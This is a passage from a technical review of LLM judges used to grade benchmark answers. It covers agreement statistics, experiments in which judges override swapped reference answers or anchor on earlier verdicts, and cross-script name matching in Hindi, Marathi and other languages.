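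For each answer, Cheng and colleagues also average three verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes every time. In their comparison, a panel of three different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, gave the same ranking of the models under test, although judges from different companies can share errors.

### Judging with and without a reference

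Some evaluations give the judge only the question and the candidate answer, and ask whether the answer is right. This is usually harder, because the judge has to know who won the award rather than compare two names. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference. The paper calls grading with a reference answer *answer matching* and reserves "LLM-as-a-judge" for grading without one, although many other papers use that term for both.

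Chandak and colleagues report agreement as *Scott's pi*, which adjusts for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the average of the two graders' acceptance rates. A pi of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The invented grader from the first section gave the right verdict on 96.8% of answers. It accepted 5.6% of them and people accepted 3%, so p is 4.3%, chance agreement is 91.8%, and pi is only 0.61. *Cohen's kappa*, a more common measure, differs only in calculating chance agreement from each grader's own acceptance rate. In this example it is also 0.61.

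The first test used MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers software can check by rule. The graders assessed answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to the hardest problems. DeepSeek V3 reached a pi of 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. Even a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth the size of DeepSeek V3, reached 0.97 with a reference answer.

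Mathematical answers hardly need an LLM judge, so Chandak and colleagues also used two multiple-choice benchmarks with answers in ordinary language. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions. They removed the answer options and used the correct option as the reference. Human graders checked 800 responses from four leading models. The graders used web search and calculators where necessary and spent an average of more than a minute on each response. The results cover the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that had only one correct answer and that two annotators both considered specific enough to answer without the options.

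On both benchmarks, the two people agreed with each other slightly more than with the best models that had a reference. Even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 came close to human agreement. All the judges without a reference did worse. Two of the strongest, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, made more than 80% of their errors by accepting wrong answers, so a judge without a reference is likely to overstate a model's score.

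This is good evidence for giving the judge a reference, but weaker evidence about names. The filtering removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and mathematics. It also removed questions with several correct answers, some of which would have been the hardest to grade. The human graders compared each response with the reference, so the study measures whether the models match responses to references as people do. It can't show what happens when the reference is wrong and a judge overrules it.

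### Agreement in studies from 2026

Many benchmark papers now compare their judge with a sample of human verdicts. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember the events of a long task, gives its judge a much shorter prompt than SimpleQA's. The judge must consider factual correctness, completeness and relevance, then reply "yes" or "no". The prompt has no rule about names, typos or hedging. For the human comparison, at least two people graded each of 300 answers from GPT-5.2, and a third settled any disagreements.

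*KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses exam questions with whole-number answers and checks its judge against a matching rule instead of people. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) examines each field of the references that AI agents write. The table also includes the statute benchmark and Ravikumar's test on catalogue titles from the earlier sections. A judge is labelled "strict" if it mostly erred by rejecting correct answers and "lenient" if it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. Percentages in the last column are shares of all answers.

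| Task | Judge | Sample | Agreement | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about fire-safety statutes (*Beyond Case Law*) | GPT-4o | percentages only | 88.3% | Strict: 0.9% wrongly accepted, 10.8% wrongly rejected |
| Memory of a long task (*AMA-Bench*) | Qwen3-32B | 300 | 92.7% | Strict: 2.3% wrongly accepted, 5.0% wrongly rejected |
| Whole-number exam answers (*KCSAT-ML*) | GPT-5 | 70,431 | 99.3%, with rules | Lenient: 0.50% wrongly accepted, 0.19% wrongly rejected |
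| Fields in literature references (*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*) | LLM with a rubric | 521 | 80.4% | Strict |
| Whether a model declined to answer (*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*) | GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 84% | Saw too many refusals |
| Titles of films, businesses and toys (Ravikumar) | A Claude model | 201 | 88.1% | Strict: 4.0% wrongly accepted, 8.0% wrongly rejected |

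The tasks differ too much for the rows to be used to rank the judges. The highest figure, 99.3%, comes from the easiest task, comparing whole numbers, and covers only the 74% of the model's replies in which the rules could find a final answer. The remaining replies are harder, and they are the ones for which a judge is most useful. *KCSAT-ML* concludes that the judge had no systematic tendency in either direction, but 351 of the 483 disagreements were lenient and 132 were strict. The net effect on the score was only about 0.3 percentage points.

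Strictness is more common in the other rows. One reason, seen in the statute benchmark, is that the official answers were sometimes brief and the judge tended to reject responses that gave more specific details. The judge was also too lenient about names. It often accepted a generic answer that failed to name a required body, such as the Ministry of National Defense, where human graders marked the answer down. The prompt asked only whether the answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive", so the judge had to decide whether the name was essential.

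It is not clear that newer judges agree with people more often than older ones do. *KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark about newly coined Korean words, uses Claude Opus 5 as its main judge. The judge agreed with a human expert on 89.3% of 150 verdicts about whether an answer was an exact match, with a kappa of 0.77. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from several cultures, individual judges reached kappas of about 0.8 with human annotators. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges. Many had kappas between 0.77 and 0.81, including Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, at 0.81, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.77.

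This is partly because people also disagree with each other. In *CulturalRiddles*, the judges agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed among themselves. A judge that makes fewer real mistakes still can't raise its measured agreement much beyond that level unless the human labels also become more reliable.

A judge's errors can also depend on which model it is grading. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* were too lenient with the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. A plausible explanation is that a strong model's wrong answers are more convincing. Agreement measured on a weaker model's answers may therefore overstate how often the judge and people would agree on a stronger model's answers.

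### Why high agreement says little about names

A high agreement rate may mainly reflect a sample in which most answers are correct. In *LEGAL-UQA* (2024), a benchmark of constitutional questions for Urdu speakers, the judge matched the human verdict on 995 of 1,116 answers, or 89.2%. But people had accepted 1,067 of the answers, so a grader that accepted everything would have agreed with them 95.6% of the time while catching no errors. The judge caught 37 of the 49 wrong answers but also rejected 109 correct ones. Its kappa of 0.34 is a better guide to its performance than the 89.2% agreement rate.

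Kappa and pi correct for an uneven mix of right and wrong answers, but not for an uneven mix of easy and hard pairs. Almost any grader will be right when a candidate gives exactly the name in the reference, or a completely unrelated one. In the study of literature references, exact matching, with or without normalisation, settled the easy pairs, which made up 94.1% of the fields, and only the rest went to the LLM judge. On a sample of those, the judge and a human annotator agreed 80.4% of the time. If people accepted all the verdicts from the matching rules, overall agreement would be nearly 99%, even though the annotator disagreed with about one in five of the judge's verdicts.

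Some of these disputes were about whether two identifiers referred to the same work. A paper can have one DOI (a permanent identifier for a document) as a preprint and another as a journal article. The judge treated such pairs as mismatches, while the annotator recognised two versions of one work. The errors barely affected the study's conclusions, since replacing the judge's labels with the annotator's on the sampled fields changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Such errors would matter far more in a study of whether models identify preprints correctly.

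How researchers choose their sample also changes the result. Before *KoAGE* adopted its judge, the candidate judges graded 566 pairs with known answers, including 410 deliberately wrong ones, and were right 96% to 97% of the time. The 89.3% agreement came from real model outputs, chosen to cover the different scores the judge gave. Prepared wrong answers are often easier to reject than the near misses that models produce.

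In *CulturalRiddles*, individual judges rejected only about 5% of the answers that people had labelled "correct", but 25% to 29% of those labelled "different valid answer". If 5% of all correct answers were in the second group, a judge would reject about 6% of correct answers overall, and that average would almost completely hide the weakness. Unlike an alias, a valid alternative solution to a riddle may name something else entirely. But both require the judge to accept an answer that looks unlike the reference, so this result is a reason to test aliases separately.

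No rate in the table covers only the names of people or places. Ravikumar's test on catalogue titles comes closest. SimpleQA contains many names, but Wei and colleagues did not report their grader's accuracy by type of answer.

Their check could reveal little about misspellings, as a rough calculation shows. About 34% of SimpleQA's reference answers are people or places, so a sample of 300 verdicts would contain about 100 of them. If one in twenty of those involved a doubtful spelling or an alias, the sample would include only about five such pairs. A judge could get all five wrong and still agree with people on 295 of the 300, or 98.3%.

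Smaller samples provide even less evidence. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test of AI assistants on questions about EU law, a human reviewer agreed with the judge on all 50 sampled verdicts. Even with no errors in 50 random verdicts, the true error rate could be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level. If the mix of answers was the same as in the SimpleQA calculation, the 50 verdicts would probably include at most one doubtful name.

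To measure a judge's error rate on doubtful names to within about ten percentage points, researchers would need roughly 100 such pairs. To find that many by sampling at random from a benchmark with that mix, they would have to label nearly 6,000 answers. They can label far fewer if they search for the doubtful pairs first, for example by setting aside every answer that an exact match accepts. They can then report the judge's errors on those pairs separately.

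## When judges depart from the reference or the evidence

Agreement rates show how often a judge errs, but not why. To find a cause, researchers alter one part of what the judge reads, keep the rest the same, and see whether the verdict changes. Such experiments have examined the judge's own knowledge, earlier verdicts left in the prompt, and names the judge may recognise.

### When the reference contradicts what the judge has learned

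Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with wrong ones and checked whether judges still graded by them. (Lee also led the work on expanding alias lists in *Return of EM*.) One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference is Gianluigi Buffon, and one replacement is Jens Lehmann. GPT-4o wrote a full-sentence answer to fit each reference, which gives four pairings:

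| Reference shown to the judge | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon (original) | Buffon | accept |
| Buffon (original) | Lehmann | reject |
| Lehmann (swapped) | Lehmann | accept |
| Lehmann (swapped) | Buffon | reject |

The judges used SimpleQA's prompt, which defines a correct answer by comparison with the reference. A judge that follows this prompt grades all four correctly, regardless of who actually won the award.

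The questions came from Natural Questions, PopQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and FreshQA, which labels facts by how quickly they change. The two main kinds of swap were random and plausible. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, Buffon became Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A plausible swap used a wrong answer GPT-5 had written to look like a reasonable mistake. The researchers kept only replacements that all thirteen judges considered wrong.

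The table shows results for five of the judges on SciQ with random swaps. Accuracy is the average over the two candidate answers.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the answer that matches the swapped reference (ideal: 100%) | Accepts the original answer against the swapped reference (ideal: 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
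| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

The last two columns show that GPT-4o rejected about 86% of both kinds of answer, so its score of 49.8%, though near chance, did not come from guessing. In effect, an answer had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge to be accepted. Llama-3.3-70B accepted the original answer more often than the one that matched the reference. A judge that ignored the reference and graded from perfect knowledge would score 0%. Qwen-3-4B-think, a version trained to reason at length before answering, usually accepted either answer. Soft exact match would probably have done better than most of these judges, because an answer written to fit a reference normally repeats the reference's words.

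Further tests link the failures to what the judges had learned. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference, the accuracy gap between original and swapped references almost disappeared on Natural Questions. Accuracy fell more when the swapped reference named a very famous person than when it named an obscure one. One such swap replaced John Hurt with Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man. On FreshQA, accuracy fell less for facts that change quickly than for stable ones.

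The vanishing gap is not conclusive. On those questions the original reference contradicted the judge's answer, so a judge that always relied on its own knowledge should have been less accurate with the original reference than with the swapped one. Accuracy was roughly equal, which suggests that the judges could follow either reference. Their knowledge was probably weak here, since they had got these questions wrong. The results for fame and freshness also fit this explanation, since a contradiction seems to matter most when the model has learned the fact well.

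In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points in any of eight comparisons and never dropped below 95%. These results are evidence against their claim that the problem is a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. The study includes no model newer than GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

Reasoning seems to be part of the explanation. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while its reasoning version lost 13.8. But reasoning hardly helped the 4-billion-parameter models, which lost 44.3 points without it and 40.0 with it. Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning increased its loss from 48.7 points to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which this request had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in every case the judge had overridden the reference. One swapped reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*,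 and the judge rejected a matching answer because the enemy is Shere Khan. The weakness is common but varies a great deal between models, so benchmark authors need to measure it in the judge they use.

Random swaps also exaggerate the risk for an ordinary benchmark. A real mistake in an answer key is more likely to resemble a plausible swap, and plausible swaps caused smaller losses. GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on SciQ and between 8.4 and 13.0 on the other datasets, while Llama-3.3-70B lost 13.2 on SciQ and at most 3.5 elsewhere. Most references are also right, and a correct reference usually agrees with the judge's knowledge. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in a manual check of 30 ordinary verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error involved the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", for which the reference answered a different reading, such as who plays the girl in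 the 2003 film. The model under test replied that the two characters have no names. The judge ignored the reference and accepted this reply, which was arguably reasonable.

The grading rules in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) let the judge depart from the reference and accept an answer under a "World Knowledge Override", which is to be used sparingly. The override helps when the reference is wrong and the model is right. But the score then depends partly on which wrong references the judge happens to notice, and the judge may also override a correct one. It would be safer to have the judge grade by the reference and separately report any reference that looks wrong, so that a person can correct it.

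Instructions alone may not make a judge follow the reference. When the prompt told GPT-4o to grade only by the reference and not to use outside knowledge, it still lost 34.1 points on SciQ with random swaps, down from 48.7. Benchmark authors can test their own prompt by running swapped references on a few hundred of their questions. This takes little labelling, because they know the right verdicts in advance and need people only to check the swaps. Plausible swaps are more realistic. The two swapped pairings need separate figures, because GPT-4o and Qwen-3-4B-think had fairly similar accuracy but failed in opposite directions. Since the test measures only whether a judge follows the reference, it doesn't show whether the judge recognises an alias.

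### Questions that the judge cannot answer

Gaps in a judge's knowledge cause a different problem. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) uses 160 questions that financial professionals wrote with reference answers, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people graded each of the 1,200 answers three times. Five of the six models then acted as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

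In one task, the judge chose between two answers, exactly one of which was correct. In another, it marked a single answer correct or incorrect. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders as Cohen's kappa.

| Task, and GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, GPT-4o was right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
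| Two answers, GPT-4o was wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Single answer, GPT-4o was right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single answer, GPT-4o was wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a correct reference, agreement was much lower on questions that GPT-4o could not answer. The comparison is cleaner in the task with two answers, which always has equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the single-answer task, the proportion of right answers can differ between the groups of questions, which affects kappa. In both tasks, a human-written reference removed most or all of the difference in agreement.

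However, the reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 when given a human-written reference and 0.61 when given a GPT-4o answer that people had verified. Their kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference that people had edited to be wrong. The edited references led judges to reject correct answers. Faulty references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those references were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

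These judges followed wrong references too readily, whereas Lee and colleagues' judges often refused to follow them, probably because the questions differed. Many of the finance questions need a calculation, so the judge may have no answer of its own to compare with the reference. SciQ mostly asks for facts that models know well. Krumdick and colleagues did see judges overrule a wrong reference, but most of the unexpected acceptances were reasoning errors, such as claiming that the answer and the reference agreed when they did not. The answers were long explanations rather than names, so the kappas may not apply to name matching.

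Benchmark authors could use this result before grading begins. The judge first answers every question without seeing the reference, and a program or another model flags the questions where the judge's answer differs from the reference. A flag may mean that the judge lacks the knowledge, that the reference is wrong, or that the comparison missed an alias. There may be too many flags to examine them all. In Lee and colleagues' samples, GPT-4o's own answer differed from the reference on 327 of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and 96 of 1,000 from SciQ. But people can start with the flagged questions when they verify references, and researchers can report the judge's error rate on them separately. If a judge has no references, its verdicts on questions it can't answer deserve little trust.

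### An earlier verdict in the prompt

Sometimes a judge checks another grader's decisions, for example after a matching rule has made a first pass. A judge that sees the earlier decision may simply go along with it. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, call this tendency *anchor bias*. They looked for it in the task of deciding whether entries in two databases describe the same entity, which is very close to record linkage.

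Two of their database pairs were general: DBpedia with Wikidata, and DBpedia with YAGO. A third paired two medical vocabularies, MeSH and SNOMED CT. Automatic systems supplied the matches, and the researchers drew random pairs from outside them as non-matches. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 then gave each pair a score from 0 to 10 under three prompts:

- The *evidence-locked* prompt shows the decision and asks how well the evidence supports it. It forbids outside knowledge and sets out eight steps of reasoning.
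- The *minimal* prompt shows the decision and asks how well justified it is, with no further guidance.
- The *label-free* prompt hides the decision and asks how likely the two entries are to describe the same entity.

The main result uses AUC, which the paper defines for the first two prompts as the chance that a correct decision gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When judges could see the decision, AUC ranged from 0.12 to 0.87 and was often below 0.5. When the decision was hidden, AUC was 0.98 to 1.00 on the general databases for a matching system called NeuSymEA, and 0.93 to 0.95 on the medical ones for another system, EasyEA. Ravideshik and Kejriwal conclude that judges fail to tell right decisions from wrong ones when they can see them.

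The published figures cast doubt on this. Half of the decisions shown to the judges were "match", and about 97% of NeuSymEA's matches on DBpedia and YAGO are right. The other half were "non-match" decisions about two random entries, which almost never describe the same thing, so nearly 99% of all the decisions should have been correct. A judge that accepted almost all of them should therefore have had a precision of about 99%, but the reported precision is about 50%. That is the share of "match" decisions in the sample, so the calculation seems to have compared "match" decisions with "non-match" decisions instead of right ones with wrong ones. If so, a low AUC only means that judges gave higher scores to "non-match" decisions, which would be sensible because two random entries are obviously different, while a true match often leaves some doubt.

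Hiding the label also changed the judge's task from rating a decision to predicting whether the entries matched. Ravideshik and Kejriwal acknowledge that they can't attribute the improvement to the missing label alone.

Another experiment reversed the displayed decision and left everything else unchanged. Under the evidence-locked prompt, scores moved by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the judge, the databases and the matching system. Claude Opus 4.7's scores changed the most. The displayed decision clearly affects the score, but a good checker's score should also change, because if "match" deserves a 9, "non-match" for the same pair deserves about a 1.

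The direction of the change is more informative. The researchers counted a score as following the label if it fell when "match" became "non-match", or rose when "non-match" became "match". If all the original decisions were right, a perfect checker would lower its score after every reversal. That would count as following the label only for the original matches, which are half of the pairs. Under the evidence-locked prompt, scores followed the label in at most 50% of pairs in 12 of 15 conditions. For EasyEA's decisions on DBpedia and Wikidata, Claude's score moved by more than two points in 99% of pairs and followed the label in 50%, as a perfect checker's would.

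The clearest sign of anchoring came from EasyEA's decisions on DBpedia and YAGO, where scores followed the label in 70% to 80% of pairs under the minimal prompt. Even this sign is uncertain, because judges that saw no label also gave high scores to most of the supposed non-matches in that sample. Some of the original decisions may therefore have looked wrong on the evidence.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal also scored 102 pairs, including non-matches chosen to be difficult. With the decision visible, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with their consensus at a kappa of 0.871, close to the 0.902 between the two researchers. A judge that only repeated labels would probably not agree so closely. But the researchers saw the same decisions when they scored under the first two prompts, so this comparison would not reveal a bias they shared with the judge.

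*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that earlier verdicts can mislead. GPT-4.1 sorted messages from marketing campaigns into three compliance categories, and its answers were checked against human labels. Its task was to classify the message, not to rate someone else's decision, so seeing a wrong label gave it no reason to change its answer. An earlier classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% of these correctly without seeing the wrong label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. For another 219 messages, the researchers inserted a wrong label chosen at random. GPT-4.1 switched to the inserted label on 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without it. The prompt also gave an attempt number and described the item as a revision, so the label may not account for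 the whole effect.

A warning to disregard earlier labels removed the estimated loss of accuracy in this task, but it did not help in a separate test in which GPT-4.1 gave numerical scores. Giving judges tools to check the evidence does not fully protect against error either. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that a false note about an earlier review could overturn up to 40% of correct verdicts by judges with such tools.

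The simplest protection against anchoring is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt. The judge compares the candidate answer with the reference, and a program then compares the new verdict with the old one. Human reviewers need the same protection. Researchers can test a judge for anchoring by varying only the earlier verdict in its prompt.

### Names that the judge recognises

A judge may also give too much weight to a name it recognises. To see what their judges relied on, Ravideshik and Kejriwal took 500 true matches from each pair of databases and altered the entries in seven ways, such as anonymising the names, removing some of the other evidence or shuffling its order. The table shows how often a score fell by more than two points after they anonymised the names. Each range covers the three prompts.

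| Judge | DBpedia and Wikidata | DBpedia and YAGO | MeSH and SNOMED CT (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.4–11.8% | 1.2–15.6% | 18.4–66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0–2.8% | 0.6–2.6% | 34.6–63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.2–3.4% | 0.0–0.6% | 48.0–68.8% |

On the medical pairs, each of the other changes caused a fall that large in at most 7% of cases. Even removing half of the other evidence made little difference. Ravideshik and Kejriwal take this as a sign that the judges rely on recognising names instead of reasoning from the evidence.

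A simpler explanation is that the two medical vocabularies describe their entries with entirely different properties, so without the names there is little left to compare and a careful judge should become less confident. By contrast, entries for a film in DBpedia and Wikidata may still share a director, a cast and a release date. If recognition of familiar names were the main cause, scores should have fallen more on the general databases, because their films and people are better known than most medical terms. Claude's scores also fell most often under the evidence-locked prompt, which told it to treat every entity as unknown and use only the evidence supplied.

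The experiment can't show that judges rely on names too much, because every pair was a true match, so a shared name was never misleading. A better test would include pairs like one of the paper's examples, in which two entries were both called "The Fast and the Furious" and listed the same director, but one described the 2001 film and the other the whole series. The matching system correctly labelled them a non-match, and the judge gave that decision only 3 out of 10. Hiding the label didn't correct for the misleading name, and the model rated a match at 8 out of 10.

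An answer grader can't ignore names, since it often has nothing else to compare. Researchers can instead vary how familiar the names are and report the errors for each group. For instance, they can give a head of state and a minor official the same kind of misspelling. Familiarity may have opposing effects. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a judge follows a wrong reference more readily when the reference names someone obscure. But the judge probably finds aliases of obscure people harder to recognize, because it is less likely to have learned them.

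## Other scripts, technical synonyms and shared names

A judge has less information about a name when it appears in a form that was rare in the judge's training data. This often happens when answers are in another language or use technical terms. Spelling rules also work poorly on such names.

### Why names change between writing systems

A *romanisation scheme* is a set of rules for writing another script in Latin letters. Most scripts have several schemes, which give different results. The table shows the name Krishna romanised under two schemes from its Hindi and Marathi spelling in the Devanagari script. IAST, which scholars use, adds marks to Latin letters to distinguish similar sounds. ITRANS was designed for plain keyboards and uses capitals and letter combinations.

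| Part of the Devanagari name | IAST | ITRANS |
|---|---|---|
| k | k | k |
| r, used as a vowel | ṛ | RRi |
| sh | ṣ | Sh |
| n | ṇ | N |
| a, built into the last consonant | a | a |
| Whole name | kṛṣṇa | kRRiShNa |
| In lower case, without marks | krsna | krrishna |

Neither result is "krishna", so exact match rejects both even after normalisation. The edit-distance similarity between the two romanisations is only 0.63.

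Vowels also cause spellings to vary. Written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, so the letters m-h-m-d can become Muhammad, Mohammed or Mohamed. With Devanagari, a romanization scheme may write out a built-in vowel that speakers no longer pronounce.

Languages also build names differently. Hungarian and Chinese put the surname first. Some names include the father's name. In Indian identity records, for example, "Rajesh So Hari" means Rajesh, son of Hari, so it should not match "Hari" (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026, *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*). In Latvian, a name's ending changes with its grammatical role. William Shakespeare is "Viljams Šekspīrs" as the subject of a sentence, but "of William Shakespeare" is "Viljama Šekspīra".

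### Matching names in Marathi and Hindi

*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise two names for the same person when only the script changes. It used 601 pairs from Wikidata, each pairing a person's main name with an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. Every name had an *attested* form (one already in use) in both Devanagari and Latin letters. The models answered yes or no to whether the two names belonged to the same person. Each true pair had a false counterpart, usually naming two people with the same occupation, such as Lady Gaga and Reese Witherspoon.

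The table shows the results for questions in English, with sensitivity measured on the true pairs and specificity on the false ones.

| Model | Sensitivity, both names in Devanagari | Sensitivity, both in Latin | Specificity, both in Devanagari | Specificity, both in Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.2% | 56.3% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 97.3% | 98.1% | 21.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.9% | 67.8% | 85.3% | 93.7% |
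| Mistral-Small 24B | 27.7% | 68.1% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 82.7% | 87.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

Qwen and Mistral-Small missed many more true pairs in Devanagari than in Latin script, while Gemma accepted most pairs of any kind and made more false matches in Devanagari. Sarvam-M, which its developers adapted to Indian languages, had a small gap between the two scripts. When the questions were in Marathi, Qwen's sensitivity fell to 8.5% in Devanagari and 35.1% in Latin.

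These pairs are harder than most that a grader sees, because they are usually different names rather than two spellings of one name. But the gap between scripts remained among the 154 pairs whose Latin forms were more than 80% similar. With questions in Marathi, Qwen accepted 10.8% of those pairs in Devanagari and 32.1% in Latin.

A grader may also have to compare an answer in one script with a reference in another. With the main name in Latin script, the alias in Devanagari and the question in English, Qwen accepted 66.0% of true pairs, more than when both names were in Latin script.

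Much of the loss came from the model's threshold for answering "yes". Gopal and colleagues added a constant, chosen on separate pairs, to Qwen's score for "yes". On 120 new pairs in Devanagari, with questions in Marathi, sensitivity rose from 5.8% to 80.8%, while specificity fell only from 99.2% to 95.0%. This doesn't prove that Qwen knew who the people were, because a simple classifier based on spelling similarity did even better, with 88.3% sensitivity and 98.3% specificity. Still, a judge that gives scores may need a different threshold for each script, and one that returns only a letter can't be adjusted in this way.

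Qwen splits a Devanagari name into 16.5 fragments on average, compared with 5.7 for the attested Latin form. In another test, Gopal and colleagues gave Qwen each Devanagari name separately and checked whether the name's internal representation was closest to that of the correct Latin name, out of 601 candidates. It was for 41.0% of Marathi names with ten fragments or fewer and 16.8% of those with 21 or more. The Hindi figures were 42.7% and 21.5%.

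Gopal and colleagues tried romanising the names with five automatic schemes, putting the romanised name either in place of the native one or in brackets beside it. The table gives Qwen's accuracy on held-out pairs, with ranges across the schemes.

| Form of the names | Questions in Marathi | Questions in English |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari only | 53.7% | 66.7% |
| Automatic romanisation instead | 52.3–54.8% | 55.0–57.9% |
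| Devanagari with romanisation beside it | 53.5–55.4% | 67.1–73.3% |
| Attested Latin form | 70.6% | 78.1% |

Replacing the native name with its romanised form did not help, and it made results worse when the questions were in English. Adding the romanised form beside the native name helped somewhat in English and hardly at all in Marathi. The romanisation schemes shortened the names to 7.7–10.4 fragments, but they reproduced the attested Latin spelling for only 0.8% to 4.5% of names. They produced "gamdhi" for Gandhi and "iliyata" for Eliot, the latter with a final vowel that is not pronounced. Benchmark authors would do better to add attested spellings to the reference, for example from Wikidata, than to romanise names automatically.

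The problem extends beyond Devanagari to Malayalam, a script from southern India. On 374 of the same pairs, Qwen accepted 5.3% of true pairs in Malayalam script and 48.8% in Latin script. A program produced about three-quarters of the Malayalam forms, and one speaker then checked them. None of the five models has more than 24 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in the strongest current judges is unknown.

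### Specialised and larger models

Training a small model on relevant names can make it much better at matching them. Chourasia and colleagues built a matcher for Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports platform that checks its users' identities. They trained Llama 3 8B first to split names into parts and then to decide whether two names match. On 50,000 pairs labelled by staff, it was right 99.02% of the time, compared with 85.4% for GPT-4o and 57.4% for edit distance. Without the training in splitting names, it was right 95.7% of the time.

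The published precision and recall imply that about 80% of the pairs were matches. Accepting every pair would therefore have beaten edit distance, and GPT-4o must have accepted about two in five of the non-matching pairs. The labels also follow the company's own conventions. "Subham" and "Shubham" count as one name, but "Vipin" and "Bipin" count as two, although Bipin is the usual Bengali form of Vipin. A model trained on such labels learns these conventions, so it may perform worse elsewhere. The data are private, so this is hard to check.

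Model size matters less consistently. *Evaluating LLM Judgment on Latvian and Lithuanian Short Answer Matching* (Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 3,012 Latvian and 4,830 Lithuanian answers. Language models wrote these answers by altering a reference answer. Some alterations kept the meaning, for example by using synonyms, and others changed a key detail such as a name, date or place. The table gives F1 scores with and without worked examples in the prompt.

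| Judge | Latvian, no examples | Latvian, examples | Lithuanian, no examples | Lithuanian, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.97 |

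Both the largest models were nearly perfect, but Qwen2.5 7B came close with a tenth of the parameters. EuroLLM scored very low mostly because of its output format, since without examples it gave no readable verdict on 2,845 of the Latvian answers. Mistral Nemo's Lithuanian scores are doubtful because the paper also reports that, without examples, the model accepted only 30% of the answers reworded with synonyms.

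The reference answers averaged 24 words in Latvian and 29 in Lithuanian, so a judge could usually rely on the rest of the sentence. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that these models can recognise a name with a different ending when it appears alone.

### Chemicals, genes and organisms

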